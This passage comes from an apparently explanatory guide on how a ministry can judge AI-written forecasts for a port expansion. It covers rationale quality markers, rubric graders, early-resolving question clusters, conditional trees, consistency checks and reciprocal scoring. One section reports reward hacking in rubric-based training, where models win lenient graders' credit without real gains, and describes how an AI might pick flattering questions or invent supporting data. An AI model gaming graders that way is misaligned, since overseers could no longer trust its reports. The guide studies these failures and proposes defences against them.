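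Scenarios may still be useful for forecasting. A LASSO regression can drop a pattern because other patterns carry the same information, and causal reasoning on its own was not negatively correlated with accuracy. The individual weights are also hard to interpret. For example, calling an outcome inevitable raised the quality score while extreme confidence lowered it, although the two descriptions overlap. Nobody assigned people to reason in these ways, so careful people may have both made better forecasts and written better rationales.

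### Better at rejecting than at choosing

When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score, most of the improvement came within the lowest three groups. The average result against the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. Keeping only the 10 or 20 highest-scoring forecasts out of 30 also did little to improve the median forecast.

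The accuracy measure probably explains part of this. If the crowd gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the crowd's Brier score is 0.01. A perfect forecast would beat that by only 0.01, but a forecast of 90% would lose to it by 0.80. When the crowd is mostly right, a forecaster can do much worse than the crowd but hardly any better. The length of the rationales may matter too, since the median is 35 words. Overconfidence is easy to see in a rationale that short, but an excellent forecaster's advantage may lie in knowing which source to trust, and that might not show.

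The markers are therefore a reasonable way for the ministry to throw out weak drafts. Under the earlier selection formula, picking the highest-scoring of ten drafts would yield a gain of about 0.29 standard deviations, but the formula assumes that the score is as informative among high-scoring drafts as among low-scoring ones.

### What human raters rewarded

In the tournament's last season, forecasters used a checklist of good forecasting habits to rate other people's rationales from 1 to 5. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the quality score on the same 5,190 rationales. They had fitted the score's weights using only earlier seasons.

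| Correlation with accuracy | Quality score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The second difference could be chance (p = 0.097), because only 141 forecasters had enough rated rationales. The first is too large for that.

Raters preferred long rationales. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relationship with forecast accuracy. In a regression, length had more weight in the ratings than any of the 50 patterns. Extreme confidence, the pattern that most strongly predicted inaccuracy, hardly affected the ratings. Raters correctly saw many patterns as good or bad signs, such as by preferring facts to vague generalities, but they misjudged the patterns' relative importance. Because an AI can easily produce long rationales, the preference for length would probably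 mislead an official more than it misled the tournament's raters.

Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the low correlation. Two people's ratings of the same rationale had a correlation of only 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. The average of 11 ratings has a reliability of roughly 11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33), or 0.84, so another group of 11 would have ranked the rationales in much the same order. The raters shared a fairly stable idea of quality that had little to do with accuracy. If one official rated the rationales alone, the expected correlation with accuracy would be lower than the group's, at about 0.04.

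However, the comparison wasn't quite fair to the raters, because only GPT-4o received the probability that went with each rationale. The raters couldn't judge whether the forecast matched the reasoning, which was the most useful pattern.

A second dataset, from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teams, contained 42,809 rated rationales for 24 questions that were settled in summer 2025. GPT-4o's training data ended before those outcomes, but it may have included some outcomes from the 2011 to 2015 tournament. With the weights from that tournament, the quality score had a correlation of 0.16 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and human ratings again did better, at 0.19. The quality score again correlated better with the accuracy of forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33 for human ratings.

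With only 24 questions, the small human lead on single forecasts might not appear on another set. But 0.19 is far above 0.07, even though the ratings still correlated most strongly with length. This may be because these raters judged how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast, instead of how well it followed a checklist. Readers' impressions can evidently carry some information about accuracy, at least when the writers are people explaining their own forecasts.

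### Other ways to grade an argument

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on questions from the betting site Kalshi, uses a shorter rubric. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, had Claude Sonnet 4 grade models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five points:

- the choice of sources;
- the evidence taken from them;
- how the model combined that evidence;
- how well the reasoning led to the stated probability;
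- how the model dealt with uncertainty.

The models differed most on the third and fourth points. The fourth closely resembles the match between forecast and rationale that mattered most in the tournament, which is some reason to think both findings are real.

Across the eleven models in the paper that have both an average grade and a Brier score, the two measures correlate at −0.87, so the models with higher grades also forecast better. Three weak models account for much of this correlation. Among the other eight it is −0.61, which could be chance. The rubric can therefore help a ministry tell a strong forecasting model from a weak one, but the correlation doesn't show that the rubric can tell a sound argument from an unsound one by the same model.

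Yang and colleagues also had people grade 170 of the models' rationales with the same rubric. The human and AI grades differed by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point of each other. As with the ratings of workplace scenarios, much of this agreement could be due to chance if most grades fell in a narrow range.

Another approach is to teach an AI judge how specialists evaluate a text. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about AI answers to news questions, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted a judge until it reproduced experts' labels. Two experts separately applied the standards to new examples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.83 on types of source, 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned politically.

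The expert guidance made a large difference. The guided judge's agreement with experts about which sources were bad had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI agents that wrote their own rubrics from a brief description of the task. But when the guided judge ranked whole answers by the quality of their sources, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

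A judge like this could help check the port draft's sources. It is less suitable for step (d), because Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement with experts, not with later events. They also acknowledge that expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction, and port experts get just as little practice checking ten-year forecasts against results.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for written analysis by American intelligence agencies. The standards include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives. They also include making accurate judgments, but a reader usually can't check accuracy when the report comes out. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people apply a rubric based on the directive to 64 reports about invented intelligence problems.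 Individual raters' scores were unreliable despite training, but the average scores of several raters were reliable. The researchers recommend using at least three raters.

| Method | Agreement | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality markers (Karvetski and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.59 between two language models | 0.19 per forecast in the tournament, 0.16 in the second dataset |
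| Human ratings in the tournament | Kappa of 0.24 between pairs of raters | 0.07 per forecast |
| Prophet Arena rubric | Over 94% of human and AI grades within one point | Shown between models, not between rationales |
| Standards for AI news answers (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Alpha of 0.65 to 0.83 between two experts | Not tested |
| Directive 203 (Marcoci and colleagues) | Poor for one rater, good to excellent for groups | Not tested |

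These measures of agreement aren't directly comparable, but raters seem to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. Three officials are more likely to agree on whether the port draft cites a historical rate than on whether its reasoning is good.

Asking an AI grader one narrow question at a time can give worse results. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score 500 rationales on each pattern separately instead of on all 60 together, and only about 60% of the scores stayed the same. When the only question was whether the forecast contradicted the rationale, GPT-4o reported a clear contradiction in 497 of the 500. The problem didn't appear when it scored all the patterns together, probably because the list included the opposite pattern. An official who asks a chatbot only whether the port draft contradicts itself may learn nothing from the answer.

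### From short rationales to a ten-year scenario

The tournament's questions usually stayed open for weeks or months, and some of the markers may work only over such periods. Karvetski and colleagues describe a forecaster who was asked whether talks on North Korea would resume before January 2014. Twelve days before the deadline, the forecaster gave a 2% chance and explained that time was running out. Thinking about the deadline is a good habit on questions like this, because little usually changes in twelve days. In ten years a rival port can be planned, built and opened, so the ministry can learn much less about step (d) from the same habit.

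Other markers seem more likely to carry over. Overconfidence is a mistake at any horizon, and looking at similar past events is probably more useful when there is no recent news. Nobody has tested either assumption on ten-year forecasts. The weights in the quality score came from short-range questions, and the right weights for a scenario could be quite different.

The port draft also lacks probabilities, which the method needs so that a grader can check whether they fit the reasoning. An official could ask the AI for a probability and a short rationale for each of the four steps, which would make the material more like the tournament's. Grading the full narrative would be riskier because it may run to thousands of words, and a long text has more room for every pattern, good or bad.

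Perhaps most importantly, all the tournament's writers were people. Looking up how often governments fall before making a forecast takes effort, and the marker may partly reflect that effort. An AI can produce a paragraph of historical comparison for every forecast, good or bad, so the official would learn little from the marker. Tailored cover letters similarly became less informative to employers once workers had an AI to write them.

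Even human forecasters may write rationales that justify their forecasts after the fact. Yang and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in language models. They compared forecasts made with their usual prompt and with one that asked for explicit reasoning on the rubric's five points. Brier scores did not differ significantly for any of the 12 models. They concluded that the extra reasoning served mainly as a structured summary and didn't improve the forecasts.

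### Learning to display the markers

If a ministry grades AI drafts by their reasoning, whoever writes the prompts will eventually include the grading criteria. An experiment within the tournament suggests that this could raise the drafts' scores without making them more accurate. The organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to probability training, which taught several of the habits that score well on the markers. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who hadn't. The trained group wrote longer rationales and scored higher on five markers, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, but its accuracy was practically the same (−0.12 against −0.13 on a scale where higher is better).

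The comparison shows that scores on the markers can rise without a measurable improvement in the forecasts. The forecasters had no reason to game the markers, since nobody was scoring the markers at the time. The comparison was too small to show that the training was useless, and Mellers and colleagues had found that it improved accuracy in the first year.

Developers already train language models on rubrics, especially for tasks without a single right answer. A grader, usually another model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model this way on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading models from different companies check the grader's decisions.

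With a weak grader, the reward rose sharply, but stricter judges found much less improvement. Among the criteria the grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement, merely implied the required claim, or discussed the right general topic. A port draft could benefit from the same errors. If a criterion requires both how often ports have lost half their traffic and why this port differs, a paragraph about a famous port in decline might pass without containing either.

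A stronger grader reduced the problem. The judges then rejected 15 to 28% of new successes, and that share didn't grow during training. But better grading couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on AI judges for these comparisons, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Still, the result resembles the length effect among human raters, since a checklist rewards an answer for what it includes and a longer answer can include more.

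Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off within rubrics. As a model's total score rose during training, its scores on some aspects of quality fell. They propose comparing answers with each other on each aspect separately, so that a model can't make up for a weak aspect with high scores on others. An official can do something similar by rejecting any port draft with a serious flaw, such as ignoring past disruptions, however well it scores on the rest.

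Another defence, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't easily rely on a fixed template. The ministry could keep its criteria out of the prompt and change some of them between drafts. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions secret for much the same reason. Secrecy is less effective against a model that has already learned to write what graders generally like. It can also make drafts worse, because an AI that doesn't know the criteria may leave out a useful historical comparison it could easily have made.

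The ministry can limit that drawback by asking openly for things it can check outside the text. If the draft includes the claim that 5% of comparable ports lost half their traffic within a decade, the official can ask which ports those were and look up their figures. A model that has only learned to display statistical reasoning may invent the list, but a few searches would show that the ports or figures were made up. Even if the list is genuine, someone has to decide which ports are comparable, because the rate for ports that depend on a single canal could be several times the rate for ports in general.

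## Turning a scenario into questions that can be settled early

Figures from comparable ports describe the past, and the ministry can't settle step (d) until it has its own traffic figures for year ten. But it will know by year two whether insurance premiums have doubled. Peter Scoblic, of the American think tank New America, and Philip Tetlock proposed using early answers like this to work out which scenario is approaching.

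### Question clusters

New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) summarises Scoblic and Tetlock's argument in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should reconcile scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners first write several different futures, then a "question cluster" for each one. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, describes a cluster as a group of testable hypotheses. Forecasters give every question a probability and revise it as news comes in.

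A cluster for the port draft might contain three questions with a deadline at the end of year two:

- Will the canal premium that a named broker publishes stay at double today's level or more for 90 days in a row?
- Will either of the two large shipping lines sign a contract of five years or longer with a port on the alternative route?
- Will the rival port have signed its construction financing?

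The wording has to be this precise because people will otherwise argue about the answer. Slides on strategic foresight from Treasurers Roundtable (2021) recommend the "Clairvoyance Test": someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but a question about marrying a named person by this time next year passes.

In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman turn the idea into a procedure for policy staff, which they describe as exploratory. Planners break each scenario down into driving forces and observable signals, write questions about the signals and keep the most informative ones. They then feed the forecasts on those questions back into the scenarios. If an answer contradicts a key assumption, they reconsider the scenario without waiting for its last step.

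### Conditional trees

Choosing the questions is the hard part. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, an outcome even more remote than the port's traffic.

In interviews of about an hour, each person first estimated the probability of extinction. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability the most. They picked the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer repeated this for two later dates and drew the answers as a tree showing how each event changes the probability of the final outcome. A separate team turned the experts' ideas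 into 75 precise questions, sometimes changing a threshold to make the answer less predictable.

Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 and about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist, estimating how likely a yes was and how likely extinction would be after a yes. The measure is the expected fall in uncertainty about the final outcome:

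value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

Here p is the current probability of the outcome, q is the probability of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and after a no. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. Dividing by H(p) gives a percentage of the most uncertainty that any question could remove.

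Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The comparison favors the interview questions, because nobody had chosen the popular ones for what they would reveal about extinction. The best 2030 question removed only 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and one person accounted for most of that. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction a hundredfold if the event happened. The measure records how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should change them.

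Drawing a tree may itself affect the estimates. When seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for 16 combinations of events, two of them put the probability of extinction at roughly four times their estimate in the earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether recent news or the exercise caused this, but Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities when they considered many specific futures.

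The method takes a lot of work, but AI could do much of the writing. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and find the answers several months later.

### What the answer at year two is worth

By the marine economist's earlier figures, the port has about a 0.24 chance of losing half its traffic if premiums double, and a 0.05 chance if they don't. Rounding 0.24 up to 0.25 gives

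P(d) = 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.19.

At year two, the answer moves this risk up to 0.25 or down to 0.05. The expected squared shift is

0.7 × (0.25 − 0.19)² + 0.3 × (0.05 − 0.19)² = 0.0084.

The answer improves the expected Brier score for step (d) by the same amount, from 0.154 to 0.146. On the entropy measure, the question is worth 0.048 bits, or 6.8% of the maximum.

The ministry can compare other questions in the same way. The figures below are invented, but every row is consistent with a starting risk of 0.19.

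| Event by year two | Chance of yes | Risk of (d) after yes | Risk of (d) after no | Expected squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums double | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0084 |
| A ship catches fire in the canal | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The canal closes for a full year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.186 | 0.0017 |
| The rival port signs its financing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0294 |

In this example, learning whether a ship had burned would not help the ministry judge step (d), however dramatic the event. A year-long closure would change the risk greatly, but it almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and an AI asked for "key warning signs" may do the same. The question about financing is dull, but it is worth three and a half times as much as the one about premiums.

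An informative question isn't always useful for the decision. With the earlier payoffs, building in two phases is the best choice at a risk of 0.19 and is worth 78 million euros. If the ministry could wait for the premium figures, it would build in phases after a yes and build everything after a no, which would raise its expected gain to about 94 million, before any cost of the delay. But if the engineers had ruled out phases, knowing about premiums would be worth nothing. The full expansion would exactly break even after a yes, so the ministry would have no reason to cancel after either answer. Knowing the answer to the financing question would still be worth 48 million, because a yes raises the risk to 0.40 and makes cancelling the better choice.

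### Early signs with weak links to the outcome

Answering a good early question still leaves most of the uncertainty. The answer about premiums removes about 5% of the expected squared error for step (d). The concerned experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study thought that questions that resolve by 2030 would remove only 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070. The superforecasters saw little difference between the two periods, so this pattern may be specific to the experts, and only four to six of them answered each question.

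When the links are weak, it makes sense to use several questions and repeat them each year. The method is still useful, because a small shift can change a decision when the estimated risk is near a threshold. The ministry's estimate of 19% is not far above 14%, the threshold below which building everything beats building in phases.

People may also disagree about which links are strong. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI and sceptics of the danger found mostly different questions informative. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of harm, while the worried group looked more to alignment research. A marine insurer and a shipping economist may similarly need different questions about the port, so the ministry should ask both for their conditional probabilities.

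### Questions that flatter the story

An AI that writes both the scenario and the questions, though convenient, could earn an excellent score on questions that teach the ministry almost nothing. Suppose it asks whether premiums will rise at all by year two and gives this a 95% chance. If it is calibrated, its expected Brier score is about 0.05, much better than the 0.21 it would expect from the question about doubling. Suppose also that the risk of step (d) is 0.195 if premiums rise and 0.095 if they don't. The expected squared shift in that risk from learning the answer is then only 0.0005.

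*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested how well models choose questions when they have no scenario of their own to defend. For each of 293 events on the betting site Polymarket, eight models wrote a question that should have an answer within a given 30-day window. The study then measured how far the market's probability for the main event moved between the day before and the day after the answer came out. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average shift of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only the three strongest models did significantly better than random timing.

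Hindsight is an unfair standard, since nobody could have foreseen every large market move. Learning the answers to Opus's questions also improved other models' average Brier score for the main events from 0.198 to 0.176. Newer models may choose better questions, because stronger models generally did so in this test.

Small differences in wording mattered a lot. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, one main question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Opus's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, but the charges four days later moved it by only 0.002 because traders had already reacted. Likewise, if the port question requires premiums to stay doubled for 90 days, the shipping lines may have made their decisions before the ministry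 gets its answer.

Dai and colleagues also found that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent. These coincided with market movements but improved other models' forecasts only modestly. A shipping line's statement that it is "reviewing its routes" would similarly fit the port story, but a signed contract would be better evidence.

The ministry can make flattery harder by having a broker or another company's model propose some of the questions, including events that would make step (d) less likely. Someone other than the scenario's author should supply the conditional probabilities, because the AI could make a trivial question look important by claiming that the answer would change everything. The official should write down 0.25 and 0.05 before year two. Otherwise, if premiums rise by only 60%, the AI can easily claim that the scenario is just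 delayed.

### Scoring the AI's early forecasts

If the AI gives step (a) a probability of 0.7 and premiums double, its Brier score is 0.09. The doubling also raises the estimated risk of step (d) to 0.25, regardless of the AI's score. An adviser who had given step (a) a probability of 0.2 would have scored 0.64, and the ministry should still have raised its estimate. The figure of 0.25 is also an untested judgment. If the true risk after a doubling were 0.10, the AI's score for its premium forecast would still be 0.09.

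The official can use a larger set of questions to judge whether the AI deserves some trust. Suppose the AI gives each of ten independent events a probability of 0.7, and the official initially thinks it equally likely that such events happen 70% of the time or 50% of the time. If seven of the ten happen, the chance that the AI is calibrated rises from 50% to 69%. If only four happen, it falls to 15%. The evidence is weaker if the questions all concern the same canal. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, ten questions provide less evidence than three independent ones.

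A bad record would justify giving less weight to the AI's estimates for the later steps and more to how often comparable ports have lost half their traffic, but it wouldn't show that the port is safe. A good record would justify using the AI for more two-year forecasts, but it would support step (d) less strongly, for the same reason that grading "AI 2027" couldn't confirm that scenario's later events. The ministry learns more about step (d) by scoring forecasts about the links, such as whether a line will leave within a year of a doubling.

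### Do models adjust their forecasts properly?

To use early answers, an AI has to revise its later forecasts by a sensible amount. Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What If TSF*, tested this with 114 cases about natural gas prices, the value of the dollar and support for political parties. A model forecast the next 20 values from past figures and general background, and then forecast them again with a scenario added. The tests checked four things:

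- direction: the forecast moves the way the scenario implies;
- contrast: opposite scenarios give clearly different forecasts;
- intensity: a stronger version of a scenario moves the forecast further;
- restraint: irrelevant information leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

GPT-4o passed 88% of the tests for direction, 85% for contrast, 74% for intensity and 85% for restraint. MoiraiAgent, which combines GPT-4o with a specialised forecasting tool, did slightly better on direction but passed only 72% of the tests for restraint. Scenarios describing what really happened reduced GPT-4o's average squared error by 15% but improved its forecasts in only about two-thirds of cases.

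The weakness on intensity matters most for the ministry, because its decision depends on how far the risk rises, whether to 0.25 or to 0.60. For most scenarios, Jang and colleagues could test only the direction and order of the changes, because there was no real outcome to compare them with. When they compared some revisions with similar real cases, GPT-4o's came only 11% closer to what had happened than making no revision.

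Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used real news instead of scenarios. They compared models' revisions with those of Metaculus forecasters for 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, and concluded that the models changed their probabilities too little. The direction of the models' revisions (up, down or unchanged) matched the forecasters' in at most 35% of cases, about what random guessing would achieve. When asked only for the direction, the best model reached 49%. Giving the larger models all the news so far, instead of just the latest item, reduced agreement.

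Part of this failure may come from the test. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't make the small changes that most news warrants. They were also small open models, far weaker than the ones a ministry would use now, and GPT-4o is old too. An official can run a similar check in a few minutes by asking the AI for the risk of step (d) if premiums stay flat, double or triple, and if the port repaints its cranes. If repainting the cranes changes the answer, or tripling premiums changes it less than doubling them, the AI's conditional probabilities aren't worth using. Passing the check would show that the AI reacts sensibly, but not that 0.25 is right.

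### Forecasts whose condition never comes true

If premiums don't double, which has a 30% chance, nobody can ever score the AI's estimate of the risk after a doubling. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between correctness under observable conditions and under counterfactual ones. It adds that a forecast can affect which conditions occur, for example when a ministry reads a warning and cuts its fees.

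Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100, opened four of the institute's indicators to public forecasting. For each indicator, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if it occurs and if it doesn't. Only one of those conditions will be met, so the other forecast can never be scored.

A ministry can partly avoid this problem by asking the AI about many canals and ports. Out of 20 conditional forecasts, about 14 will eventually be scored if each condition has a 70% chance of coming true, but only about one will if each has a 5% chance. The untested forecasts will therefore mostly concern rare, dramatic events, which scenarios are also most likely to feature. Consistency checks don't require outcomes, so they can catch some of the errors in these forecasts.

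### Whether probabilities narrow thinking

Many planners would object to turning a scenario into questions that can be settled early. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who developed quantitative methods for long-term policy at RAND, reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable, according to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006). But a question about premiums in year two is much more modest than that one. Asking for "plausible" values instead of "probable" ones also had little benefit in Derbyshire and colleagues' experiment.

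A stronger version of the objection is that tracking a few questions can draw attention away from dangers they don't cover. Staff can easily write a precise question about a premium or a permit, but will rarely write one about a danger they haven't thought of. A ministry that tracks its three questions carefully might not notice a drought that is lowering the canal's water level. Planners can reduce this risk by writing the scenarios before anyone assigns probabilities. Once a year, they can also list the most important shipping news that none of their questions covered and write new questions about it.

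## Scoring forecasts that will not be settled in time

Even with good early questions, nobody can score the forecast for step (d) until year ten, and nobody can ever score a conditional forecast whose condition doesn't come true. Researchers have proposed two kinds of score that need no outcomes. Consistency scores measure how badly a forecaster's probabilities break the rules of probability. Agreement scores reward a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

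### A bet the AI can't win

The marine economist gave step (a) a 0.7 chance, and step (b) a 0.6 chance if (a) happens, so the chance of both is 0.42. Suppose the AI gives the same figures. In a separate conversation, the official asks only whether two large lines will reroute for good by year four, and the AI answers 0.35. The chance that the lines reroute at all can't be lower than the 0.42 chance that premiums double and the lines then reroute, so at least one of the AI's numbers is wrong.

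If the AI had to bet at its own odds, the official could make a guaranteed profit. The official pays the AI 35 euros for a contract that returns 100 euros if (b) happens, and charges it 42 euros for one that returns 100 euros if both (a) and (b) happen. The official keeps the 7-euro difference whatever happens.

| What happens | Received on (b) | Paid on (a) and (b) | Official's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
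| Premiums double and the lines leave | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| The lines leave without a doubling | 100 | 0 | 107 |
| The lines stay | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is vulnerable to one if and only if the stated probabilities fit no single probability distribution. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. Here the profit is 7 euros on contracts worth 200 euros, so the measure is 0.035.

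The bet doesn't show which number is wrong. If 0.35 is right, the chance of the whole port story is at most 0.35 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.12, instead of 0.15. If the chain is right, the chance of (b) must be at least 0.42.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency tests for AI systems whose decisions people can't judge directly. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after a felony was added to the defendant's record. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse over time, although a record can't get worse.

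A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but the ministry also needs to know whether an AI with few contradictions is more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten checks on questions that came due between May and August 2024. One check that closely fits the port story multiplies the probabilities of three linked steps and compares the result with the forecaster's direct answer for all three together. For steps (a) to (c), the direct answer should be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.29.

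The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score. Some questions came from forecasting websites, and a model wrote the others from news articles.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked steps | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three linked steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

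The checks on linked steps did best, which is encouraging for scenarios. One reason may be that they are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the one on two linked steps, because the probability of both steps happening should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, rather than 0.5.

Better models tend to do better on any test, so some of the correlation reflects general ability rather than consistency. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined. The comparison covered only a small group of models, all now old.

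Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern with a different subject. They asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall within certain ranges, and put each question in a separate conversation. Ranking the models by coherence or by Brier score gave nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.91). But incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A ministry that replaced an incoherent model with a coherent one might therefore see far fewer contradictions but only slightly better forecasts.

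Wording also affected coherence. Questions that linked two shares or several days produced more contradictions, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. A ten-year scenario has both linked events and many details, so the official would probably get more coherent answers by asking about each step in a short, plain sentence than by pasting in the whole narrative.

Newer tools can remove many of these errors. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. However, an AI that calculates the chance of (a) and (b) from its own earlier answers will always be consistent, so the test shows the official only that it can do the arithmetic. The check is more informative when the AI answers each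 question in a fresh conversation.

### What to do with a contradiction

The AI gave a 28% chance that the port would lose half its traffic and an 82% chance that it would not, which add up to 110%. Taking 5 points off each answer puts the risk of that loss at 23%, keeping the first answer puts it at 28%, and keeping the second puts it at 18%. All three corrections make the probabilities add up to 100%, but only the first and third put the risk below 25%, the level at which the full expansion breaks even.

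Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted related answers to remove contradictions between them. It became more consistent on the checks they had used to make the adjustments, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasons behind each probability. One model wrote questions related to each original question, such as ones about the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, or easier and harder versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave each question a probability and a rationale. A smaller model then read all the probabilities and rationales for a group of related questions and revised the probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalised large changes from the original forecasts.

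On questions published between May and July 2026, the average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, or by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%. Without the rationales, the gain in accuracy was only 2.7%. Another model, which reconciled the forecasts without this training, produced perfectly consistent numbers that were 4% less accurate than the originals. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1, which an official could do today, improved accuracy by 6.6% and removed roughly half of the inconsistency.

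The full method is harder to apply to the port. The training used questions with known outcomes, and the outcomes for year ten aren't known yet. The method could resolve the inconsistency between 0.42 and 0.35, since it handles cases where one event implies another, but it doesn't cover conditional probabilities, such as the 0.6 chance of step (b) after a doubling. The ministry could still use the main idea by showing the AI its two answers with the reasoning for each, and asking which facts it overlooked in one of them.

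### Predicting the other panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two teams that can't communicate, and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows. If the other team is skilled and careful, its members will say roughly what the evidence supports, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to study the evidence.

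Suppose three people win a prize if they all name the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They can all say zero without doing any work, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that careful work becomes the only stable outcome if three assumptions hold: everyone knows that at least one person will always work carefully, expects careful work to lead others to the same answer, and finds the prize worth the effort.

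Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. The participants were randomly split into three groups. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third by lottery. The first two groups had nearly the same typical error scores (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both did better than the lottery group (−0.34). When the researchers scored people's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal-scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded on real outcomes.

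So people try about as hard to match good forecasters as to match reality. The experiment doesn't show that good forecasters are worth matching on questions ten years ahead, because every question it used had an answer within a month.

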